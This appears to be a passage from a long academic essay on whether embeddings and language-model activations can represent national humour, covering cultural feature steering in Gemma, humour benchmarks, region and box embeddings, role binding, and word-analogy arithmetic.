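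A perfect score was impossible because many customs belong to several countries. The labels also overlapped, since the United Kingdom, England and Scotland were separate answers. Most mistakes were between neighbouring or culturally related countries, as expected if concepts are graded and overlapping.

Khanuja and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features that people can label. Statements about England, Scotland, Ireland and the United Kingdom shared features for British culture and British political bodies. Statements about East Asian countries activated some of these features far less than average. A feature for tea responded to 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly to England, China and Turkey. In a yes-or-no hierarchy, tea would be either British or not, whereas Gemma links it strongly to some countries and weakly to others.

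To see what these features do, they averaged the features for the target country, subtracted the average for the other 21, and converted the difference into a vector v in the model's activation space. They then steered the model by replacing each activation h with h + αv as it wrote, where α sets the strength of the steering. The steered model answered about 25 general requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite. They compared these answers with unsteered answers to the same requests with "I am from" and the country's name added.

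Two language models judged the pairs. They preferred the steered answer for faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted one in 24%, with the rest tied. For the rarity of the cultural details, they preferred steering by 53% to 17%. Khanuja and colleagues had set the strength for each country at the lowest value that beat the prompt on the judges' culture score, which favours steering in this comparison. The gains varied by country and were modest for the United States, Canada and England. Without any cue, 33.1% of Gemma's answers were already closest to its pattern for the United States and 26.9% to its pattern for the United Kingdom, so steering towards Britain had less to change.

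Only one of the requests was for a joke, and it had to make a robot laugh. The experiment shows that Gemma has directions for British culture in general, and that adding them changes what it writes. It is not known whether any of these directions concerns irony or understatement.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can find information that a model does not use. Gultchin and colleagues could predict the number of letters in a word from its vector, with a correlation of 0.52, probably because short words tend to be common and informal, but a program using those vectors need not rely on word length. Similarly, a probe's success at naming countries shows that Gemma's activations contain information about the country, but not that Gemma uses it to generate text.

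Steering is better evidence because researchers intervene in the model and check whether its output changes. But Khanuja and colleagues added many features at once, so their results do not show which ones mattered. Steering a model strongly enough can also put it into a state that it would never reach by itself, and its output in that state is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Steering also failed for some countries whose culture Gemma evidently represents. When Khanuja and colleagues steered towards Egypt, the answers won 5 of 25 comparisons for faithfulness against the simple prompt and lost 11. For Israel, they won 5 and lost 10. When the researchers combined steering with the words "I am from Egypt", the answers for Egypt won 13 and lost 5. They suggest that the model needed an explicit cue to identify the country, but say that the reason remains unclear.

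Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found similar problems with values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers picked 600 by hand and measured the probability a model gave each answer. They steered three small open models along two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Some models responded strongly while others barely changed, and steering a model along one scale also shifted it along the other.

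The two scales are also correlated among people, so the shift may reflect something real about human values, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to adjust one trait alone. Steering a model towards "British humour" could easily bring in politeness, class and tea along with the irony.

A more direct check would be to remove the features for British culture and ask the model to continue scenes from British and American sitcoms. If it got worse only at the British scenes, that would be good evidence that it uses those features to represent British comedy.

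### Explaining, ranking and writing jokes

Tests of language models on jokes measure at least three abilities: explaining why a joke is meant to be funny, choosing the joke people would find funniest, and writing a new one. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others, just as a person can understand a joke without finding it funny.

In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) isolated the first ability with a test called HumorBench. It contains about 300 captioned cartoons, described in words and taken mostly from the caption contest of the American magazine The New Yorker. For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must mention. In one, a shark carrying a swimmer on its back asks another shark for help with the groceries, and the explanation has to say that the swimmer is the groceries.

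OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of these facts, and several other leading models of early 2025 covered about 80%. On the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 scored 59.85%. The language model that marked the answers agreed with human experts 92% of the time but tended to be lenient, so the true scores are probably a little lower. Newer models may well do better.

How well models explain a joke also depends on its type. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight models explain 600 jokes, 150 each of four types, and scored the explanations by hand for accuracy and completeness. The models did best on puns that use two meanings of one spelling. Puns on words that sound alike were harder, probably because the models learn from text, which gives them little direct information about sound. Jokes from Reddit were harder still, especially topical ones.

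One of the topical jokes depended on the "Tide Pod Challenge", a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry capsules. The larger models recognised the reference, but one of the smaller ones explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters. The jokes were all from 2019 or earlier, so the training data covered the period of the events. To explain such a joke, a model has to connect an unstated reference to the right event, and these references are a large part of what an outsider misses in national humour.

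Reasoning training may help models with humour, but the evidence conflicts. Narad and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, scored 79.8%, against 72.2% for the model it was built on. Loakman and colleagues tested two smaller models that had learned from R1's answers. Neither beat the best ordinary models, and the smaller one did worst of the eight models tested.

*MEMEBRIDGE* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding across cultures with 621 American memes. The 63 Chinese participants chose between the correct explanation and two wrong ones, with two people answering for each meme. They were right 58.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, which was trained largely on English text, was right 75.4% of the time. The study did not ask Americans the same questions, so some of the errors may come from confusing memes or poorly designed wrong answers. When memes required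 cultural knowledge, the participants were no worse at choosing the explanation than they were for other memes, but they were worse at judging whether the tone was positive or negative.

Predicting what people find funny is harder. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players fill a blank in a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 of the recorded rounds twice. They picked the human player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. A program that ignored the sentence and picked the card that had won most often in other games matched the player 19.11% of the time.

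This result does not show that the models are bad judges of humour. Each round had only one player, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first. Tastes may vary so much that 20% is close to the best any judge could do without knowing the player. The popularity program also had the advantage of learning from 84,110 other rounds, while the models had no examples.

The models agreed with one another much more than with people, a finding that is harder to dismiss. Depending on the pair, two models picked the same card between 21.4% and 44.9% of the time, partly because they tended to choose cards by position in the list, such as third or last. Most of the models also chose jokes about bodies far more often than people did, and all five chose fewer about politics. The players were mostly Western, yet the choices of models trained largely on Western text did not match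 their taste.

In *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write funny captions for images in either a "Western" or an "Eastern" cultural context. On a ten-point scale, the captions' fit to the context rose from 5.49 to 6.63 for Western and from 5.22 to 6.30 for Eastern. Their humour scores rose only from 6.41 to 6.67 for Western and from 6.63 to 6.68 for Eastern. A better cultural fit evidently did not make the captions much funnier.

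After an intermediate round of training on Western captions alone, the model's Eastern captions scored 5.98 for humour, lower than before. A further round with 800 Eastern examples raised the score to 6.68. This suggests that a sense of humour learned from one culture does not simply carry over to another. But the Western captions were in English and the Eastern ones in Chinese, so the drop may have as much to do with language as with culture. The two categories are also far too broad to support conclusions about national humour, because they group Britain with the United States and China with Japan.

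### Stereotype or practice?

The main objection to premise 4 is that a direction for "British humour" may encode the reputation of British humour rather than how British people joke. Travel writers, newspaper columnists and tourist boards have produced a lot of text about dry British wit. An embedding learned from that text will place "British" near "dry" whether or not British humour is unusually dry. John Clarke made a similar complaint about people who call New Zealanders laconic.

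Gemma's features give some support to this. The ones most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy concern food and culture. The difference probably reflects what English-language writers discuss when they mention Russia, as Khanuja and colleagues suggest. Their method added to the problem because GPT-4.1 wrote about half of the statements that defined each country's culture. The resulting vectors therefore partly reflect how that model describes each country.

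The judges may also reward stereotypes. For a prompt requesting a story about a boy and his kite, one version steered towards Egypt has a narrator called Ka-Ra and a kite covered in hieroglyphs, with a picture of the god Horus. The unsteered version, whose prompt named Egypt, is about a boy called Youssef whose grandfather gave him a red and gold kite. The judges gave the steered story 6 out of 10 for cultural faithfulness and the unsteered one 5. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures. The cultural fit scores in the captioning experiment have a similar weakness, because a language model gave 80% of them.

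People have the same difficulty with other cultures. Zhu and colleagues asked the Americans who supplied the memes to imagine how someone from another culture might misread them, and included these guesses among the wrong answers. The Chinese participants chose them only 17.1% of the time, and chose GPT-4's wrong answers 24.0% of the time. The Americans were not thinking of Chinese readers in particular, and GPT-4 may have written more convincing wrong answers, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the Americans. But it shows how far an outsider's idea of a group can be from the group's behaviour. Prompting a model to play a member of the group does not close the gap either. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a native Chinese person, it scored 72.3%, much closer to its usual score than to the Chinese participants' score.

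Defenders of premise 4 have two good replies. First, language models learn from text in which British people are actually joking, such as sitcom scripts, fan forums and arguments between strangers, as well as from descriptions of British humour. A model could learn patterns from the jokes that no travel writer has noticed. Second, the direction that researchers find depends on the examples they use to look for it, and statements about customs will mostly lead them to descriptions.

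The other reply is that the reputation is part of the concept. If national humours take their meaning from contrasts between nations, as Rolfe argues, someone who did not know that the British are supposed to be dry would not fully understand the term "British humour". A vector that captured only the reputation would still capture part of what people mean by the term. But it would not help predict whether a British audience will laugh, which was the question in many of the hard cases for the hierarchy.

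A test could separate reputation from practice by using jokes on which the two disagree. Researchers would remove names, places and accents from a few hundred jokes and have British and American audiences rate them. The British average minus the American average gives a practice score for each joke. A separate group of people would guess that difference without seeing the ratings, which gives a reputation score. The researchers would then measure how far each joke's vector points along the model's direction for British humour. The scores below are invented:

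| Joke | Reputation | Practice | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadpan civil servant | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Man with a turkey on his head | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Deadpan cowboy | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Loud salesman | −2 | −1 | −2 |

In this example the model copies the reputation exactly, and its scores still have a correlation of 0.32 with practice because the reputation is partly true. A modest correlation with real British ratings would therefore not answer the objection. The turkey and cowboy jokes are the informative ones, because a model that only copied the reputation would get them wrong.

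Such a test would need large audiences. If the small effect sizes from Chen and Dewaele's sitcom clips are treated as correlations, detecting a difference of that size for a single joke would take roughly 70 to 135 viewers from each country, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling the results over hundreds of jokes would reduce the number of viewers needed for each one. Researchers could also use the ratings to build a second direction from the jokes that British viewers preferred, as Gultchin and colleagues did with words. If that direction predicted the ratings of new jokes and the one learned from descriptions did not, the vectors would be able to represent British humour, but only with the help of British viewers' ratings.

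## Whether vectors can hold classes, negation and roles

The experiments on funny words and cultural features tested how well vectors capture matters of degree. An ontology also holds facts that are simply true or false: every sitcom is a comedy, no person is a parking meter, and Tom teased Priya but Priya did not tease Tom. Premise 5, that learned vectors support reasoning, is plausible only if vectors can also hold such facts.

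### What similarity leaves out

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a program that used it to pass properties between similar concepts would pass them up the hierarchy as readily as down it. It would correctly infer from "dogs bark" that spaniels bark, but it would wrongly infer from "spaniels have long ears" that dogs in general do.

Opposites cause a different problem, because people use them in similar contexts. "Safe" and "unsafe" both appear near words such as "bridge", "water" and "drive", so training on co-occurrence gives them similar vectors. For example, the invented vectors safe (3, 2, 3) and unsafe (3, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 21/22, or about 0.95. A search for safe bridges could easily return a warning about an unsafe one.

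Reversing the signs in a word's vector does not produce its opposite. The vector (−3, −2, −3) points away from "safe", but it points away from "unsafe" almost as strongly, because it also reverses everything the two words share. Logical negation also differs from opposition. "Not funny" covers both a failed joke and a tax return, while "unfunny" usually describes only the joke. A similarity score cannot make this distinction, but an ontology can, by defining "not funny" with a logical "not" and "unfunny" as a subclass of JOKE.

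### Why is-a cannot be one displacement

A vector space can also store a relation as a displacement, a fixed vector that is added to one concept to reach another. In Summers-Stay's example, snow is precipitation + frozen and icy roads are frozen + road, so adding road − precipitation to snow gives icy roads. Adding the same displacement to rain gives wet roads. This works for one-to-one relations, in which each starting concept leads to a different one.

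Is-a is not one-to-one, since many classes share a parent. If a single displacement r stood for is-a, then:

dog + r = animal, so dog = animal − r

cat + r = animal, so cat = animal − r = dog

If a model represents "is a" by adding a fixed vector r, every class under "animal" gets the same vector. A class and its parent can also get the same vector. A spaniel is both a dog and an animal, so spaniel + r must equal both "dog" and "animal".

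Real systems only need dog + r to land within some distance ε of "animal". But if cat + r is also that close, dog and cat can be at most 2ε apart. "Animal" has to cover both whales and wasps, so ε must be large. Words that occur near animal words, such as "kennel", may then fall within ε too.

### Regions, boxes and curved space

Researchers have repaired this by changing the definition of inclusion. In an order embedding, A is a B if every entry in A's vector is at least as large as the matching entry in B's. With animal (1, 1), dog (3, 1), cat (1, 3) and spaniel (4, 2), a spaniel is a dog and an animal, but an animal is not a spaniel. If A is a B and B is a C, then A is automatically a C. However, the point (3, 3) is both a dog and a cat, and some such point exists for any two concepts. An order embedding therefore cannot state that two classes have no members in common, which was the kind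 of assertion that let Cyc reject an entry classing a researcher as a piece of research.

Box embeddings can represent class inclusion. Each concept has a range on every dimension instead of a single value, and A is a B if A's box lies inside B's. Boxes can also overlap partly. Suppose the box for British comedy has an area of 12, the box for deadpan comedy has an area of 8, and their overlap is 4. A third of British comedy is then deadpan, while half of deadpan comedy is British. Because these proportions are graded and directional, boxes suit national humour better than a plain hierarchy or cosine similarity.

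Boxes have their own drawbacks. The region outside a box is not a box, so "not British comedy" has no representation of the same kind. Boxes are also harder to train. If two boxes do not touch, their overlap is 0, and moving one slightly usually leaves it at 0, so small adjustments do not show which way to move it. Boxes with softened edges reduce this problem.

Hyperbolic space is curved and expands exponentially with distance from its centre, so it has more room for large trees than flat space does. A tree that splits in two at each level has 1,024 branches after ten levels. If they were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 10, they would be about 0.06 apart on a flat plane and about 68 apart on a hyperbolic one. Nickel and Kiela used this property in 2017 to embed hierarchies. Distance is still symmetric, so a program has to tell which of two concepts includes the other from something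 else, such as how close each is to the centre. Adding vectors is also more complicated, and concepts with several parents fit less neatly.

In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces, in which concepts are regions and the dimensions are features that people can name. *Integrating Ontologies and Vector Space Embeddings using Conceptual Spaces* (Bouraoui, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2022) illustrates this with a space of animals whose dimensions are size and danger. The region for mammals lies inside the region for vertebrates. A rule with two conditions, such as "anything that is B and C is also A", means that the overlap of B and C lies inside A.

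Regions also help with the pet goldfish, which fuzzy logic could not handle. Suppose that, on one dimension, pets run from 0 to 6 and fish from 4 to 10. A goldfish at 5 is two units from the centre of each class, so it is fairly untypical of both. But pet fish occupy the overlap, from 4 to 6, and the goldfish is exactly in the middle.

Gärdenfors assumed that natural properties are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. That assumption is doubtful for national humour. On a scale from purely verbal to purely physical comedy, *Yes, Prime Minister* is near one end and *Mr Bean* near the other, so a convex region for British humour that held both would also hold most American sitcoms. More dimensions could separate the British comedies from the American ones, but a person or a training process has to find those dimensions.

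Bouraoui and colleagues name two more general limits. Regions are hard to learn from data, because a region takes far more numbers to describe than a point. An ellipsoid in 300 dimensions needs 300 numbers for its centre and 45,150 for its shape. Conceptual spaces also cannot express rules about relations between two things, such as who is married to whom or who is teasing whom.

### The hierarchy inside language models

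Ordinary language models don't have boxes or order embeddings built in, but they may still learn a geometry for classes. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of the computation, where the model multiplies a vector for the text so far by an output vector for each word. A larger product makes the word more likely to come next.

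Park and colleagues required that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. From this they proved that the step from "animal" to "mammal" must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". For example, the made-up vectors animal (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1) meet this condition. Each subclass has its own step from "animal", so the collapse proof does not apply.

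The geometry also shows which of two classes contains the other. The inner product of "mammal" and "animal" is 4, which equals the inner product of "animal" with itself, so a mammal is fully an animal. But the inner product of "mammal" with itself is 5, so an animal is not necessarily a mammal. Cosine similarity loses this information because it divides by the vectors' lengths.

The researchers tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, using 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet. They estimated each class's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Members of a class should score 1 and other words 0. In Gemma, the unseen members of the noun classes averaged close to 1, and the scores fell to about 0 when the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the odds of an animal word over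 a plant word about 170-fold. It hardly changed the odds of a reptile word over a mammal word on average, although the odds for individual pairs often changed by a factor of two or more.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports them for made-up categories of unrelated objects too. Park and colleagues first rescale the space so that word vectors are nearly perpendicular, and arbitrary classes then satisfy the theorem. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the first three are "bleggs", and the first of those is a "lant". Under Park and colleagues' scaling, "blegg" is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The step from "blegg" to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), which is at right angles to "blegg" although neither class means anything.

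This objection doesn't affect the test on unseen words. Knowing 70% of the members of a nonsense class gives no information about the other 30%, as the results with shuffled vectors confirmed. But Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy scored around zero on the direction for sadness, when opposites should score below zero. Ordinary embeddings place opposites too close together, and this rescaled space makes them look unrelated.

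The pattern does not require special machinery for classes either. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. For a family tree of organisms, their fitted co-occurrence curve falls by about 70% with each extra link. They prove that word2vec vectors trained on such counts must separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Both word2vec and Gemma matched this prediction far better than shuffled vectors did, and the counts alone produced nearly the same right angles. This supports premise 4, because a rough is-a hierarchy seems to follow from the statistics of word use. However, their test left out words with more than one sense, which would exclude "humour" because it has six in WordNet.

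*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports the same right angles at every layer of the models it covers. The steps from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of about −0.30, so siblings move apart. Any even spread would give roughly this value, since the steps from a parent to any two of four evenly spaced children have a cosine of exactly −1/3.

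### Classes without inheritance

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether models use hierarchies of concepts. They learned a linear map from the vector for a concept, such as "Tokyo" in the phrase "Tokyo is part of", to the vector for its parent, "Japan". For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They did the same for people, organisations, organisms and research topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent 75% of the time. Adding the direction for a different parent made the model prefer that parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions.

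The results were less consistent in other models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms but could change the model's prediction for only 12%. The information was present, but these directions had little effect on the predictions.

Sakata and colleagues also changed a place's country and checked whether the model's predictions about its region and continent followed. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia, as inheritance requires. But across all the edits that should have changed every level, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent must often have changed without the country, which cannot happen in an ontology. In another case, the method classified dolphins as cetaceans and, one level up, as fish. The vectors hold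 most of the links between levels, but no rule keeps those links consistent.

A region-based analysis gives similar results. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, treats each attribute, such as "can fly", as a direction with a threshold, and a concept as the region beyond all of its thresholds. Here π_A(m) measures how strongly concept A shows attribute m, and the score for "A is a B" is:

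Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

σ is the function word2vec uses to make probabilities, and φ gives more weight to the attributes that matter most for B. For example, if the only attributes are "can fly" and "hunts", with the invented profiles eagle (0.71, 0.71) and bird (0.71, −0.71), then "an eagle is a bird" scores 0.67 and "a bird is an eagle" scores 0.50.

Xiong used this score to recover WordNet's is-a links from three models. The best F1 was 77.1% for animals, 68.3% for events and 69.6% for words about cognition, against about 50% for random directions. Xiong suggests that abstract concepts depend on attributes of situations, which are harder to read from a model than shape or habitat. Larger models improved most on the abstract classes. National humour is more abstract than most of these concepts, so Xiong's figures for animals are a poor guide to how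 well models represent it.

Thresholds also show which kinds of negation are easy. "Cannot fly" is the other side of the threshold for "can fly". "Not a bird" is harder, because a thing that lacks any one of a bird's attributes is not a bird, so the vectors for non-birds form a union of many regions.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Representing classes and attributes is not enough to represent who does what to whom. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for reasons of this kind that connectionist networks could not explain human thought. Their argument starts from systematicity, the observation that people who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". Inference is systematic too, since anyone who can infer "P" from "P and Q" can do so whatever P and Q are.

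Their explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. The content of a thought depends on the contents of its parts and their arrangement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not of "neighbor". A mind built this way can form both thoughts about John and the girl from the same parts.

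They then argue that connectionist representations lack such parts. A network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John", and nothing about networks in general would rule this out. *Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a "language of thought" is not an alternative to symbols.

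One objection is that thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claim. "The sketch amused Priya" makes sense, but "Priya amused the sketch" does not. They can reply that their claim covers only parts of the same kind, such as two people. A stronger objection is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar that accepts TEASES(BRITON, FRENCHMAN) and rejects the reverse. Structured symbols make systematic thought easy to explain, but only if we also assume that the grammar is general.

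### Binding who to what

The claim that distributed representations have no parts is the easiest to test, because it is mathematical. Let Briton = (1, 0) and Frenchman = (0, 1). Adding the word vectors gives the same total for "Briton teases Frenchman" as for "Frenchman teases Briton". Adding vectors for the roles, teaser = (1, 0) and target = (0, 1), does not help, because the total is (2, 2) either way. The sum shows which people and roles are present but not who fills which role.

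In 1990, Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by multiplying each filler by its role before adding. The outer product ⊗ of two vectors is a table containing every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. With a semicolon between rows:

Briton ⊗ teaser + Frenchman ⊗ target = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

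Frenchman ⊗ teaser + Briton ⊗ target = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different tables. A program finds the teaser by multiplying each table by the teaser vector. The first table gives (1, 0), the vector for the Briton, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for the Frenchman.

In this example the Briton's vector is the first column of the first table, but it need not be. With the roles teaser = (0.6, 0.8) and target = (0.8, −0.6), the first sentence becomes [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6], in which no column or row is the Briton's vector. Multiplying this table by the teaser vector still gives the Briton's vector, (1, 0). The parts are spread over the whole table, but they can be recovered exactly as long as the role vectors are perpendicular and of length 1.

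The tables grow quickly. A word vector with 300 entries and a role vector with 300 entries make a table of 90,000, and putting that sentence inside another one ("the Australian thinks that...") takes 27 million. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, an earlier account of the method, describes how the answers get gradually noisier when a table of fixed size holds too much.

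Tony Plate and Pentti Kanerva avoided the growth in size with vector symbolic architectures, which use a binding operation whose result is the same length as its inputs. Plate's method combines two vectors through a fixed pattern of products and sums. In Kanerva's binary version, binding compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. If teaser is 10110010 and Briton is 01100110, the bound pair is 11010100, and binding that with teaser again returns 01100110.

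To store a whole sentence, a program binds three pairs (teaser with Briton, target with Frenchman, and action with tease) and combines the results by majority vote on each bit. Unbinding the teaser then returns a noisy copy of the Briton string, with about 75% of the bits correct. Unrelated strings match on about 50%, and with 10,000 bits, chance rarely moves that figure by more than about a percentage point, so the program can reliably identify the Briton by looking up the nearest stored string. With 101 pairs in one string, the match falls to about 54%, which is still detectable but leaves much less room for error.

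Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, describe programs built this way, including sequences of instructions, parsers and the control logic of a turnstile. Given the state "locked" and the input "push", the turnstile's vector returns "locked" plus noise, and a lookup removes the noise. They note that such exact behaviour depends on how long the vectors are and how much each one stores.

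### Are bound vectors just symbols?

Smolensky, Plate and Kanerva showed that distributed representations can have parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma still seems to apply. A system that binds fillers to roles, recovers them and applies rules to the result looks like a symbol system that happens to store its symbols as vectors. It also fits Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system.

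The two kinds of system still differ in what they do without extra work. Let Australian = (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with Briton. "Australian teases Frenchman" then has a similarity of 0.9 with "Briton teases Frenchman", while the reversed sentence "Frenchman teases Briton" has a similarity of 0. A symbolic program would treat all three as different expressions until somebody wrote a measure of similarity. A program using vectors can also change a whole structure without taking it apart. For example, multiplying a sentence's table by [0 1; 1 0] swaps the teaser and the target, whoever they are.

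If bound vectors do implement symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that thought needs structure but wrong that distributed representations could not have it. The practical case against hand-built ontologies would still hold, because a learned vector could capture the nuances of British teasing and fill a role in an explicit structure without anyone having to list the exceptions.

But Smolensky's proof concerns vectors that someone has deliberately bound. In this example, a person chose the roles "teaser" and "target" and the multiplication to perform. Word2vec's training provides neither roles nor a binding operation, so a sentence made by adding its vectors has the same fault as (2, 2). Trained language models develop ways of binding, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that they look up facts by the order in which the text mentions them.

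## Reasoning with vectors that were not trained to reason

Premise 5 is that learned vectors support reasoning they were not trained for. Word vectors and general text-embedding models are a good test of it because any reasoning has to come from arithmetic on the vectors.

### Analogies by addition and subtraction

Offset arithmetic answers questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" It subtracts the vector for a from the vector for a*, adds the difference (the offset) to b, and returns the nearest word:

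answer = the word x with the highest cos(x, a* − a + b)

The invented vectors man (1, 0, 1), king (1, 0, 3) and woman (0, 1, 1) illustrate how vector arithmetic can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" The offset from man to king is (0, 0, 2), and adding it to woman gives (0, 1, 3). If "queen" is the nearest word to that point, the method has solved the analogy.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, tested word2vec on 19,544 such questions. Of these, 8,869 were about meaning, such as capitals, currencies and family members, and 10,675 were about grammar, such as plurals and comparatives. An answer counted only if it was exactly the expected word. With the best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on 6 billion words of news, 65.6% of the answers were correct. A random guess among a million words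 would almost never be right, and the vectors had not been trained on analogies, so this looked like strong evidence for premise 5.

Some of their looser examples were about national culture. Given the pair Japan and sushi, the method matched Germany with bratwurst and the United States with pizza, but France with tapas, which are Spanish.

### What the test left out

Mikolov and colleagues mention in passing that they discarded the three input words before looking for the nearest word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured the effect of this rule using the same kind of questions and new word2vec vectors. Without it, the nearest word to a* − a + b was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so the method would usually answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" with "woman".

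People would also rule out the input words as answers, as Linzen acknowledges. But if the method works only because someone added that rule, its success is weaker evidence that the vectors themselves encode the relation.

Even with the rule, a program can often answer correctly without using the offset. Linzen tried ignoring a and a* and returning the nearest neighbour of b. This got 70% of the plurals right, because words like "banana" and "bananas" have very similar vectors. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45%. Over all the questions, offset arithmetic scored 60% and the nearest-neighbour method 24%. The offset therefore contributes, but the headline score overstates how much.

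Accuracy also depended on the direction of the question. The method was 69% accurate from an American city to its state, but only 17% accurate from a state to a city. A state has many cities, and a single offset cannot lead to all of them, much as a single displacement could not represent is-a.

The trouble lies in the offsets, according to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), which finds that they are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. If every vector has length 1 and b* is the correct answer, then b* beats b only when:

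(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − b · b*

If the two offsets are equally long, this means the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. Offsets for the same relation share a common direction, but the angle between them is usually too large.

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) repeated the test on 98,000 questions about 40 relations. They found that offset arithmetic did best when the answer's vector was close to those of the input words, and worse the further away it was. In one example, they used ten pairs of verbs to get from "marry" to "remarry". Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", while "engage" and "reengage" gave "eloped".

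The rule against answering with an input word also causes errors. The answer to "Snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", which the rule forbids.

Rogers and colleagues also object to treating analogy as an inference rule. Mars resembles Earth in orbiting the Sun and having a moon, but this does not prove that Mars supports life. However, they found that a method trained on many examples of a relation did much better than offset arithmetic. The vectors often contain information about a relation that a single subtraction cannot extract. Extracting it takes training, which weakens the case for premise 5.

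### Why offsets exist

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why offset arithmetic works as well as it does. It treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it.

Suppose a word for a woman is three times as likely to appear near "actress" as the matching word for a man, whether or not the words refer to royalty. Then the PMI score with "actress" is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, higher for "woman" than for "man", and higher by the same amount for "queen" than for "king". If the two differences also match for every other neighbouring word, king − man + woman equals queen exactly in the table of PMI scores. Korchinski and colleagues prove that shorter vectors made from this table can keep the relation exactly.

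Their theory also explains why analogies survive when researchers remove every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the data. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 32,640 pairs of words. Only 128 of those pairs differ in gender alone, so removing them leaves the table nearly unchanged. When Korchinski and colleagues did the same with real counts from Wikipedia, accuracy fell only slightly.

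For word vectors, this is the best argument for premise 5. The pattern behind the analogies follows from how people use all the other words, so it does not depend on sentences that mention both members of a pair. But the theory assumes that attributes act independently, and Korchinski and colleagues note that words with several senses are a complication. National humour may also violate the independence assumption. If irony has a different effect in British comedy than in American comedy, no single offset for "British" will carry over from one comic device to another. The ontology's 35 weights depended on a similar assumption.

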